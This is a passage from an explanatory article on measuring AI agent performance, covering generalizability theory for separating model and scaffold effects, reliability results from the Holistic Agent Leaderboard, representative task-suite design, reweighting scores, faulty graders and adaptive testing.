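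Honest researchers can make a milder form of this mistake. Smith and colleagues fixed their tags in advance, but when they built the profiles, they kept only the tags that were associated with lower scores, because they reasoned that a demand should make a task harder. But a tag with no real effect has about an even chance of being associated with lower scores, so about four of eight such tags would be kept and would look like genuine demands.

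The difficulty labels in *LiveClawBench* have a similar flaw. Long and colleagues labeled each task easy, medium or hard by how well one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did on it. Agents tend to fail the same tasks, so nearly any agent will score lower on the "hard" ones. Qwen3.6-Plus's drop from 95.3 on easy tasks to 13.2 on hard ones is therefore weak evidence of what makes tasks difficult. The labels are also unfair to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because a task counts as hard only if that model scored 30% or less on it, while other models can score higher on the same task.

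Evaluators can avoid these problems by setting the categories before running any agents, as Long and colleagues did with their complexity factors. If a pattern turns up only afterward, evaluators can look for it in half of the tasks and check it on the other half, although with six tasks per type, that leaves only three of each type for the check.

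## Separating the model from the software around it

An agent's score measures a model and its scaffold together, even when the score covers only one type of task. That suits a buyer who will use the agent exactly as tested. But a company that plans to put a model inside its own software needs to know whether the model that scores highest in the benchmark's scaffold would also score highest in the company's.

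Generalizability theory is the standard tool for this kind of question. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed it for situations such as an exam where several examiners grade several essays by each student. Each grade then depends on the student, the examiner and the essay topic. In agent testing, models correspond to students, scaffolds to examiners, and tasks to essay topics.

### Splitting up the variation in scores

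The theory treats an agent's log-odds of success, the scale used in the Rasch model, as a sum of effects from the model, the scaffold and the task, plus interactions, which are effects of particular combinations. For example, if most models do better in scaffold X than in scaffold Y but one model does worse, that model interacts with the scaffolds. Evaluators estimate the variance of each effect, which is how much it differs across models, scaffolds, tasks or combinations.

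Suppose every model attempts the same tasks in the same scaffolds, and we want to rank the models by their average results. The reliability of the ranking is the share of variation in those averages that comes from lasting differences between the models:

Reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_IM/n_i + V_MA/n_a + V_e/(n_i n_a))

- V_M is the variance between models, averaged over all tasks and scaffolds of the kind tested.
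- V_IM is the variance of interactions between models and tasks (I stands for "item").
- V_MA is the variance of interactions between models and scaffolds.
- V_e is the remaining variance in single results, including luck. For pass-or-fail results, the logistic curve sets it at π²/3, or about 3.29.
- n_i is the number of tasks and n_a is the number of scaffolds.

The difficulty of the tasks and the average quality of the scaffolds don't appear, because they raise or lower every model's score equally.

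Take V_M = 1, V_IM = 1, V_MA = 1.5 and V_e = 3.29:

| Test | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 2 scaffolds | 0.55 |
| Unlimited tasks, 2 scaffolds | 0.57 |
| 50 tasks, 6 scaffolds | 0.78 |
| 17 tasks, 6 scaffolds | 0.75 |

In the first row, the three error terms are 0.02, 0.75 and 0.03. Nearly all the error comes from interactions between models and scaffolds, which extra tasks don't reduce. The last row uses about as many runs per model as the first (102 versus 100) but spreads them over more scaffolds.

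Reliability is the square of the correlation between measured and true ability. If abilities roughly follow a bell curve, a test with a reliability of 0.55 puts about 77% of pairs of models in the right order, compared with about 84% for a test with a reliability of 0.78.

### What counts as error

The buyer of a finished agent wants to rank combinations of model and scaffold, so the scaffold's quality and its fit with the model are part of what the buyer wants to measure. Suppose that, in the example, the variance between scaffolds and the variance of interactions between scaffolds and tasks are both 1. The variance between agents is then 1 + 1 + 1.5 = 3.5, and the error with 50 tasks is (1 + 1 + 3.29)/50, or about 0.11. The reliability is 3.5/3.61, or 0.97, so the same 50 tasks can rank agents very reliably while ranking models poorly.

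On many leaderboards, each developer picks its own scaffold. A model can then lead because its developer wrote a better scaffold, so differences in scaffold quality add error to the ranking of models. If each model in the example had its own two scaffolds, the reliability would fall from 0.55 to 0.43.

A claim that a model passes a fixed threshold, such as 50%, has even more sources of error, because harder tasks or a weaker scaffold can push every model below the threshold without changing their ranking.

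### Results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project, varies models, scaffolds and benchmarks together. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. The team found that earlier work had tested four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

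The best scaffold depended on the model. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, Claude models did better in the Browser-Use scaffold, while OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost nine times as much as SeeAct with GPT-5, though their accuracy differed by no more than two percentage points.

Specialized scaffolds usually beat HAL's general-purpose one when both used the same model. They did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. Increasing a model's reasoning effort had a less predictable effect and did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

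*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, an October 2026 study by Michael Hardy and colleagues, applied generalizability theory to a larger set of HAL results. It covers 29,923 runs on 1,117 tasks, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds, and counts one model at two reasoning settings as two models. These are the reliabilities for four of the nine benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Ranking agents | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
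|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across all nine, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for agents and 0.15 to 0.84 for models. Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability for models by at most 0.10, with the largest increase on τ-bench Airline, a set of customer service tasks.

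The figures for models match the study's estimated variances only if n_a is 1, so they describe a ranking made with a single scaffold. Adding scaffolds would help far more than adding tasks. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the limit of 0.55 would rise to about 0.71 with two scaffolds and 0.88 with six.

Hardy's team also estimated how similarly two scaffolds would rank models that attempted the same tasks. The correlation ranged from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. At those correlations, two scaffolds would put about 55% and 82% of model pairs in the same order, respectively. The low correlation on Online Mind2Web fits HAL's finding that Claude and OpenAI models do best in different scaffolds on that benchmark.

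Scaffolds also affect which tasks a model solves. The study estimated an 84% probability that scaffolds interact with tasks more strongly than models do. With a new scaffold, a model can therefore solve some tasks it used to fail and fail others it used to solve, while its average score stays the same. A developer would notice this only in the results for individual tasks.

The team estimated how reliable a model's percentage score would be under other tasks and scaffolds. Scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, and their reliability was close to zero on several.

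### Pooling benchmarks

Some models do better on a particular benchmark than their results elsewhere would suggest. This is another source of error in claims about agentic work in general. Spreading the tasks over several benchmarks reduces it, but adding tasks to the same benchmark doesn't. With the same total number of tasks, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* projects that reliability would rise from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine. The share of model pairs ranked in the right order would rise from about 73% to 83%.

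The study's average estimates explain the gain. Lasting differences between models have a variance of 0.61. Advantages specific to one benchmark, or to one benchmark in one scaffold, add 0.57 of error variance with one benchmark but only 0.06 with nine. Interactions between models and scaffolds that persist across benchmarks add another 0.13 in both cases, because only more scaffolds would reduce their effect.

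This supports testing varied tasks, since another 50 bug reports would mostly measure the same benchmark-specific advantages again. It equally supports a pooled ranking, because averaging over varied tasks cancels those advantages and leaves a general difference between models that is reliable enough to be useful.

But a buyer with one kind of work wants to know which models have an advantage on that work. By the same estimates, general differences account for only about 46% of the variance between models on a given benchmark in a given scaffold. Pooling improves the estimate of general differences by averaging out much of the information this buyer needs.

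Pooling can also save money. The full set of HAL runs cost more than $47,000, while running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144, with a projected reliability of 0.71.

Hardy's team compared the pooled ranking with four benchmarks outside the data. On average, the pooled ranking put about 89% of pairs of models in the same order as the outside benchmark, against 73% for a plain average of HAL scores. The plain average is at a disadvantage because, unlike the pooled ranking, it doesn't account for models being run on different benchmarks in different scaffolds. But three of the four comparisons included only six or seven models, and the improvement was within the margin of error in all four.

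### Sparse data

The weakest part of the study is its evidence on scaffolds. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appeared on a single benchmark. Only 2 of the 24 models on SWE-bench Verified Mini ran in both scaffolds, as did only 1 of the 13 on USACO, a set of programming olympiad problems. With so little overlap, the study can barely separate a model's interaction with a scaffold from its general ability, so the estimates depend heavily on the statistical model's starting assumptions.

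The 95% intervals for agreement between scaffolds are therefore wide, running from 0.004 to 0.58 on Online Mind2Web and from 0.63 to 0.95 on CORE-Bench Hard. The two benchmarks probably differ, but the exact figure for either deserves little weight. The pooled result also depends on CORE-Bench Hard, which separates models unusually well. Without it, the projected reliability falls below 0.67.

The reliability study includes a scaffold that arguably should not be in its data. Kapoor and colleagues found that this scaffold, for τ-bench Airline, contained examples from the test itself, and they dropped it from their own analysis.

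*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a similar analysis of safety benchmarks, had the same difficulty with even fewer models. It estimated the reliability of its ranking of five or six models in three ways and got 0.58, 0.37 and 0, and the interval around each estimate included zero.

Low reliability can also mean that the models are too similar. Lowering only V_M in the earlier example, from 1 to 0.25, would reduce the reliability of 50 tasks in two scaffolds from 0.55 to 0.24. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect on SWE-bench Verified. Its measure of reliability, which allows only for the choice of tasks, fell from 0.99 for all 134 entries to 0.48 for the top ten. All ten solved 285 of the 500 tasks and none solved another 51, so only the remaining 164 could distinguish between them.

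### Whether model and scaffold abilities add

Ge and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about coding agents. They treat an agent's ability as the sum of the model's ability and the scaffold's. This makes V_MA zero, so the models rank in the same order under every scaffold.

They tested this by predicting results for held-out combinations of model and scaffold. Given one success and one failure on SWE-bench Verified, their method assigned the success a higher probability 93% of the time. A standard IRT model fitted to all the results reached 95%. But this is a weak test of additivity, because most of the accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard. Each task's overall success rate alone gave 85%. Two of the study's four benchmarks also used one fixed scaffold, so they couldn't reveal any interactions between model and scaffold.

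Liu and colleagues did find interactions between model and scaffold on SWE-bench Verified. In six of nine comparisons, the gap between two scaffolds changed significantly with the model. A scaffold from the software company EPAM scored slightly higher than one called Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but about 12 points lower with GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score ranged from 34% to 63% across nine scaffolds, while the top thirty leaderboard entries were all within 9 points of one another.

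Software updates may partly explain that reversal. EPAM's three submitted runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 40%, 55% and 63%. If the comparison had used the 40% run, EPAM's scaffold would have trailed Agentless on both models.

Liu and colleagues also report that an additive formula explains 98.9% of the variance in scores across 20 combinations of scaffold and model. The figure is high partly because the formula has 16 adjustable numbers to account for ten scaffolds and seven models. It would explain about 79% of the variance even if the scores were random.

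*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) formally tested whether the effects of model and scaffold are additive. Additivity failed on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, but only slightly. On Terminal-Bench, where many models ran in several scaffolds, the model accounted for 88% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 8%, and the particular pairing of the two for 4%. On SWE-bench Verified, 93 of 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so Bulut relied on 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped. In those runs, the model accounted for 81%, the scaffold for 14%, and the pairing for 5%, with wide margins of error.

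Bulut also estimated the abilities of 25 models on Terminal-Bench without using any runs in the Terminus 2 scaffold. These estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the same models' results in Terminus 2. On that benchmark, at least, models rank in largely the same order when the scaffold changes.

These findings can be reconciled with those from HAL by looking at how far apart the models were. The table gives standard deviations on the Rasch scale, along with the highest reliability that a ranking of models in one scaffold could reach with unlimited tasks:

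| Data | Spread of models | Spread of interactions | Highest reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAL, typical benchmark | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 runs | 2.26 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1.55 | 0.31 | 0.96 |

The interactions on SWE-bench Verified are nearly as large as HAL's, but its models are more than twice as spread out. If HAL's models had differed that much, HAL's limit would have been 0.92. With Terminal-Bench's spread of models, HAL's limit would have been 0.85, so Terminal-Bench's smaller interactions explain some of the difference between its limit and HAL's.

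Additivity is therefore a good approximation for models of very different ability. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* offers the plausible explanation that a scaffold can rarely lift a weak model past a much stronger one on a hard benchmark. But additivity is a poor approximation for close competitors. Among top models whose abilities had a standard deviation of only 0.3, even the small interactions on Terminal-Bench would keep the reliability of a one-scaffold ranking below 0.5. The true limit may be somewhat higher, because Bulut's estimates of interactions also include luck and unrecorded differences between versions of a scaffold.

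Models and scaffolds may also interact more strongly outside coding. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five recent models in three scaffolds on questions that require searching the web and reading files. On the harder questions, changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points, or by 14 if runs spoiled by a software defect count as failures. A scaffold that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater beat a simple loop for the Claude models, but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5. The simple loop had different web tools, which may explain part of the difference.

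*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's rank among three models on customer service tasks changed with the scaffold, but many of the gaps were a single task out of 15.

Ge and colleagues warn that additivity may break down as developers train models together with specialized scaffolds. Starace's results are consistent with this, since the scaffold's effect varied more with who developed the model than with the model's general ability.

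A company with its own scaffold should therefore run its shortlisted models in that scaffold before choosing a model. Leaderboards could make the shortlist more reliable by running every new model in one reference scaffold, as Bulut recommends, and a few strong models in every new scaffold.

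## Building a task suite that represents real use

A company that tests agents in its own scaffold also has to choose their tasks. Designers of public benchmarks must do the same for users they have never met. Both want a suite whose results predict success in a particular use. Building one takes six steps: define the population of tasks, find a list or log to sample from, draw the sample, turn each case into a task that an agent can run, grade the results, and weight them. These steps tend to exclude work that is private, long, ambiguous or hard to grade.

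### What each step loses

The population is the set of tasks that the score should describe, such as everything a firm's engineers ask a coding agent to do in a month. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, collected 4,782 agent sessions from engineers using JetBrains programming tools and analyzed the one-third that had at least three user messages. The engineers planned, asked questions about the code, reviewed it and reorganized it, and they switched between these activities within a session. Benchmarks built from bug reports cover a much narrower mix of activities. The mix also differed in three public collections of long sessions, so Slinko and colleagues conclude that no single mix is realistic for everyone and that benchmark designers should state which use they have in mind.

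Designers also have to choose whether the suite represents sessions or requests. A session with 40 requests counts once if the unit is a session but 40 times if it is a request, so counting requests gives long sessions more influence on the score.

The sampling frame is the list or log that designers sample from. Tasks missing from the frame can't enter the suite, however careful the sampling is. Companies rarely share confidential work, and many tasks that people settle in conversation are never logged.

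In a random sample, every task in the frame has a known chance of selection, which justifies a margin of error. A stratified sample draws at random within each type of task. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that only 17.1% of them used either method, while 27.0% used convenience sampling, which means taking items already at hand. Such items may not represent real use. For example, questions from an exam that bans calculators have numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so they may not show how well an agent handles harder numbers.

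A bigger sample doesn't fix the bias from non-random sampling. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) simulated a non-random sample of rated conversations, with about as much bias as a typical opt-in online survey. The bias remained as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

Some designers don't want a proportional sample. Terminal-Bench 3.0 asks contributors for the most diverse, difficult and high-quality tasks they can find. This is a good way to tell the best agents apart, but the scores don't estimate how often agents succeed at ordinary command-line work.

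Turning a real case into a runnable task removes much of its context. *MLOps-Bench* (2026) uses 31 public machine-learning projects, chosen partly because its designers could reliably freeze, build and test them. It acknowledges that its tasks can be more local, more explicit and more test-oriented than real requests. *AlphaEval* (2026), which built 94 tasks with companies that use agents, reports that real tasks change with the business and have unstated constraints that outsiders can't see. Tasks that end with a single verdict also leave out responsibilities that continue after the agent delivers its result. *Work Agents* points out that these stay open because someone has to approve the result or a later event reopens it.

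The need to grade tasks excludes more of them. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests from scientists, describes the choice designers face between restricting the tasks and relying on judges. RealClawBench, which rebuilt 281 tasks from developers' sessions, could include only tasks that a program could check. *K-Bench* keeps the requests as they arrived and has judges do all the scoring, which preserves the mix of tasks but makes the quality of the scores depend on the judges.

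These losses bias the score if the missing tasks are harder than the rest. Suppose a sample has 60 tasks that are easy to grade, where the agent succeeds 80% of the time, and 40 that are hard to grade, where it succeeds 40% of the time. Its true success rate is 64%. If designers keep 54 of the first group but only 10 of the second, the measured rate will be about 74%.

Designers who record which tasks they dropped can correct for the loss by restoring the original 60-to-40 weighting of the two groups. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) does this for test questions rewritten in different styles, since hard questions may fail the rewriting step more often. The correction assumes that the 10 surviving tasks are typical of the original 40, but they may well be the easiest.

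### Occupational taxonomies

Designers can draw tasks from three main sources: official lists of occupations, logs of real use, and experts who write tasks from their own work. The best-known list is O\*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in each occupation. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used it in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* to check how much of the labor market is covered by agent benchmarks.

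The researchers classified work by domain and by skill. The domains ranged from 23 job families down to 743 occupations that involve computers and 5,806 separate tasks, and the 41 skills included getting information. A language model then matched benchmark tasks to every domain and skill they involved, and its matches agreed with those of human annotators about 90% of the time on a sample of 90. To save money, the researchers analyzed only 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks in the 43 benchmarks, usually about 300 from each large benchmark, and compared the results with employment in 1,016 occupations.

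Together, the benchmarks covered 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 skills (85.4%). These measures are generous, because one task is enough to count a whole job family as covered.

Tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Only 1.4% of the matched examples were in management, 0.7% in architecture and engineering, and 0.3% in law, although at least 70% of the work in each of these fields is digital. A small suite can still be broad. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, has only 220 tasks but had the widest coverage of any single benchmark.

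Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance mainly to convenience, since benchmarks are concentrated in fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to check. This explanation fits the losses described above.

Employment is still a poor target distribution for most purposes. It counts people rather than tasks, and a company may not intend to hand over most of its managers' work to agents. Weighting by total pay, which the study also tried, has the same drawback. A law firm choosing an agent needs a suite that resembles its own work rather than the national economy.

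Taxonomies are more useful for finding kinds of work that a suite has missed than for supplying the cases themselves. An O\*NET entry such as "prepare adjusting journal entries" doesn't include the ledger, the company's accounting rules or the colleague who knows why two figures disagree, so somebody has to invent them.

### Usage logs

Logs contain real requests in roughly their real proportions. *REAP* (2026) builds coding tasks from developers' sessions, keeping the original wording and the mix of programming languages and task types. *REAP* reports that public benchmarks consist mostly of Python bug fixes, whereas the developers in its sessions use many languages and request refactoring, migrations and new features about as often as bug fixes.

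*ShellBench*, released in November 2026, applies the idea to personal assistants. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) started with 10,456,576 requests from users who had agreed to share them, grouped similar requests into clusters and kept the largest 250. GPT-6.1 Sol read 100 requests from each cluster, judged 233 of the clusters coherent and wrote a short scenario for each.

Developers turned scenarios into tasks by inventing a realistic workspace for each one. The workspaces had a median of 188 files, such as emails, receipts and calendar exports, and some files were out of date or contradictory. Two people checked each workspace. After an automated review, two senior reviewers both had to accept the finished task. This process produced 100 tasks, each with a request of 16 to 70 words.

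The task suite is therefore less closely tied to the 10 million requests than readers might assume from that figure. Keeping only the largest clusters removes rare requests, and each task counts equally in the score however common its cluster was. The automated review also considered difficulty, using trial runs by two models. In *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Koc said that the team wanted tasks that "gave us good signals" and that the focus was on everyday use. These aims can conflict, because a request can be typical of everyday use but not help to compare agents if they all handle it well.

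The log's users were volunteers, and the researchers had asked them not to disclose private information, so sensitive errands are probably rare in it. Because the log is private, the researchers can't release it or even summary statistics about it, so nobody else can check how well the 100 tasks match it.

Logs also record only the tasks people already delegate. Someone whose agent fills out a tax form badly will probably stop asking it about taxes, so the log will contain fewer of the tasks that agents do badly. A suite built from that log can still predict how well agents will handle next month's requests, but it is a poor guide for a company that wants to know whether agents could take on work nobody has given them yet.

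*ShellBench* tested 19 models in five scaffolds over 84,600 attempts. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average pass rate, at 62.5%, with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol about a point behind. Pass rates typically differed by 48 points between the best and worst model in a given scaffold, and by 8 points between the best and worst scaffold for a given model. Among the five highest-scoring models, the gap was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between scaffolds. Selecting the top five by score almost guarantees a smaller gap between models, but the pattern matches the coding results in the previous section, where the scaffold mattered most when the models were close.

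GPT-6.1 Sol, which placed third, also sorted the clusters, made trial runs, and graded 90 of the 100 tasks. Its ranking is harder to interpret than the other results because it might favor answers that resemble its own, or its trial runs might have led reviewers to drop tasks it completed easily.

The grading rules can also change what a realistic task measures. In one *ShellBench* task, the agent has to recommend a restaurant that suits a group's budget, schedule and diets, and name the files that support its choice. In 846 attempts, agents picked the right restaurant 828 times but passed only 220 times. Another 518 attempts failed solely because the agent did not name the required files. Without that requirement, the pass rate would have been 87% instead of 26%. The request did ask for the files, so these failures are fair under the task's terms. But users who only want a recommendation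 will find the agents much more capable than the score suggests. Requirements of this kind appear in 77 of the *ShellBench* tasks.

### Work samples written by experts

GDPval tests AI systems the way employers sometimes test job applicants, with samples of the actual work. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote the tasks, and experts compare each system's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Experts can write long or specialized tasks that usage logs don't contain, and they can invent documents that resemble confidential ones.

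Tasks chosen by experts aren't a random sample. GDPval has released five tasks per occupation, too few to represent everything a nurse or an accountant does. Its tasks also end when the agent hands in a document, so they leave out what happens when a colleague has to use it.

Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, propose that designers record four things about each task:

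- **Represented activity:** the kind of work, from a list of 18 activities such as analysis or record-keeping, which the authors derived from O\*NET.
- **Tested setting:** the materials, the tools, the agent's role and the point in the workflow where the task starts.
- **Required work product:** what the agent has to leave for the next person or system.
- **Evaluated result:** the part of that product that the grader checks.

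A task's tests often don't check everything the task asks for. In a task from APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software work, the agent has to write a script that uploads a file of user records to a storage service. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place. Hua and colleagues wrote three bad scripts, one that uploaded five made-up users, one that uploaded only the first record, and one that scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests, but adding a single check against the original file caught them all.

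They then read the tests for all 25 public tasks in the same part of the benchmark. In 13 of them, an agent could alter data it was supposed to preserve and still pass. Eleven of those 13 tasks produced collections of records, while ten of the other 12 produced a single record or value. A high score on tasks with many records is therefore weaker evidence of good work than the same score on tasks with one. The study looked at tests and not at agents' runs, so it doesn't show that agents often pass with bad data.

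Hua and colleagues call a missing check an "evaluation gap" only if the task's instructions or the benchmark's stated claims require the unchecked property. One GDPval task is to create a tool for assessing the risk of applicants for federal grants. In real use, an official would have to sign off on the tool and file it, but GDPval isn't presented as a test of those steps, so leaving them out only limits what we can infer from the score about grant management as a whole.

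A company building its own suite can combine the three sources. It can use its logs to set the proportions of each task type, have staff write tasks for work the logs don't cover, and check an occupational list to help find types that are still missing.

### Reweighting a suite with the wrong mix

Anyone who knows the mix of tasks in their own work can adjust a published score to fit it, provided the results are available by type. Take an agent with these results on a suite of 100 tasks:

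| Type | Tasks in the suite | Success rate | Share of the user's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80 | 75% | 20% |
| Office work | 15 | 60% | 50% |
| Customer service | 5 | 40% | 30% |

The suite's average is 71%, but weighting the success rate on each task type by that type's share of the user's work gives 0.2 × 75% + 0.5 × 60% + 0.3 × 40%, or 57%.

The new estimate is aimed at the right target but is less precise. If the tasks of each type are a random sample of that type, its standard error is

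√( Σₖ vₖ² pₖ(1 − pₖ) / nₖ ),

where vₖ is type k's share of the user's work, pₖ the success rate and nₖ the number of tasks. This gives about 9 points, compared with 4 for the suite's own average. The 95% interval runs from roughly 39% to 75%.

The error doubles because 20 tasks now carry 80% of the weight. Each customer service task counts six times as much as it did in the plain average, and each coding task counts a quarter as much. The effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, measures this loss. Here it is 28, so the reweighted suite is about as informative as 28 tasks drawn in the user's proportions.

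Adding tasks helps only if they are the right type. Twenty-five extra customer service tasks would reduce the standard error from 9 points to about 7, while 25 extra coding tasks would leave it almost unchanged. A moderate mistake about the mix of tasks matters less. If the true split were 30% coding, 50% office work and 20% customer service, the estimate would be 60.5% instead of 57%, a change well within the margin of error.

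Reweighting can't correct for a type of work that has no tasks in the suite. Without the five customer service tasks, the user would know only that coding and office work contribute 45 points, so the total could be anywhere from 45% to 75%, depending on how well the agent does the unmeasured 30% of the work. Scaling up the other two types gives 64%, but this assumes that the agent is as good at customer service as at the other work. *proxymate* (2026), a method for checking whether a sample can stand in for a larger population, flags gaps that are too severe for weights to correct. It recommends collecting the missing data or narrowing the claim.

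Pollsters face the same problem when few young people answer a survey. As *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) explains, they often fit a model that partially pools the groups' results, then weight its predictions by census figures. If we pool each task type's result in the example with the overall rate of 71%, counting that rate as ten extra tasks, the estimate for customer service rises from 40% to 61% and the total from 57% to 65%. This reduces random error, but the overall rate comes mostly from coding, so pooling brings back some of the bias that reweighting was meant to remove. Pooling with other agents' results on customer service tasks would be safer.

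Users may know the share of their tasks that belongs to each type and the share that is long, but not, for example, how many of their coding tasks are long. They can still weight the tasks in the suite so that both sets of shares match their own use. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) applies this survey technique to predictions on maps.

Weights also cannot restore work missing within a type, such as office tasks that designers dropped because no program could grade them.

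### Faulty tasks and graders

Reweighting depends on accurate success rates, and audits have found many wrong verdicts. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 recorded failures by agents that operate websites and desktop software. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed.

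Of the 150 failures, 15.3% were wrongly counted against the agent (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7%, the grader rejected work that completed the task, such as a correct list of five book recommendations. In the other 4.7%, the task was impossible. One such task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

The rate varied by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Wrongly scored |
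|---|---|---|
| WorkArena | 24 | 0% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 13.0% |
| OSWorld | 57 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 21.7% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 21.7% |

These samples are small, and five wrong verdicts out of 23 are compatible with a true error rate of about 10% to 42%. But the pattern of errors is consistent with how each benchmark works. WorkArena checks specific fields in a company database and had no detected errors. WebArena compares written answers with a reference, and in all five of its errors the grader rejected a correct answer. AssistantBench uses the live web, where the agents ran into search engines that didn't work and tests meant to block bots.

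Dong and colleagues did not audit passes, so their figures can't show whether scores are too low overall. Graders also pass work that should fail. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, checked ten popular benchmarks for two kinds of validity. Task validity means an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means a pass indicates success. Seven benchmarks had faults in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

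Some of these faults are large and affect only one part of a benchmark. In τ-bench, some customer requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and the agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks but only 6% of the retail tasks. Scores by task type would make this agent look about six times as good at airline service as at retail.

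Websites had changed since OSWorld's release, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section and lowered one agent's score there by 28 points. A reader comparing sections would have concluded that the agent was bad at browsing.

In general, strict graders lower scores on tasks with many acceptable answers, and lenient graders raise scores on tasks whose output is too large to check in full. Both problems can occur in one suite. *Veritas* (2026) tested the graders of 82 tasks from *Agents' Last Exam* and found that 27 accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Of 158 separate defects, 91 made the grader too lenient and 29 made it too strict. The grader for one genetics task ignored false positives, so an agent could list extra genes without losing points.

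Language model judges have similar problems. When people rechecked a sample of the *ShellBench* judge's decisions on individual requirements, they confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. An agent has to meet every requirement to pass a *ShellBench* task, so wrong fails can make tasks look harder than they are, especially tasks with many requirements. If the judge wrongly failed 2% of the requirements that an agent had met, perfect work would pass 90% of the time on a task with five requirements but only 77% of the time on a task with 13.

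Broken tasks also matter more as agents improve. If 3% of a suite's tasks are impossible, they make up 5% of the failures of an agent that scores 40%, but 30% of the failures of one that scores 90%. Measures that require repeated success can be even more sensitive. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) removed faulty and ambiguous tasks from τ-bench's airline section, which raised 13 agents' average chance of passing a task five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. Part of this rise may come from the search for faults, which began with tasks that nearly every agent failed.

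Designers can catch many faults before release by running a reference solution, which should pass, and an agent that does nothing, which should fail. They can also have people recheck a random sample of passes and failures for each type of task. The rarest types deserve the most checking if users will reweight the results. In the example above, one wrongly failed customer service task lowers the reweighted estimate by 6 points, while one wrongly failed coding task lowers it by a quarter of a point.

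## Choosing the next task from a fixed pool

Agent benchmarks are expensive to run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* reports that, on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, one run of the 50 tasks in SWE-bench Verified Mini costs a median of $163, and a run of GAIA's 165 tasks can cost up to $2,829. Some of that money is spent on tasks that provide almost no information, because a strong agent will almost certainly pass the easiest tasks and a weak one will almost certainly fail the hardest. Adaptive evaluation skips those tasks and gives each agent the ones whose results are hardest to predict.

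The method comes from educational testing, where it is called computerized adaptive testing and is used in some nursing and medical licensing exams. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) were among the first to apply it to language models, in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They fitted an IRT model to results from 102 language models, then chose questions to suit each new model, so weaker models got easier ones. Scoring models by ability instead of percentage correct better predicted their rank on related benchmarks. Choosing questions adaptively made scores fluctuate less between training checkpoints.

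### How an adaptive test works

1. Fit the Rasch model to earlier agents' results, which gives every task in the pool a difficulty.
2. Start with a prior, which is a first guess at the new agent's ability together with a margin of uncertainty.
3. Give the agent the unused task that carries the most information at the current estimate.
4. Update the estimate with the result.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the standard error falls below a chosen level or the budget runs out.

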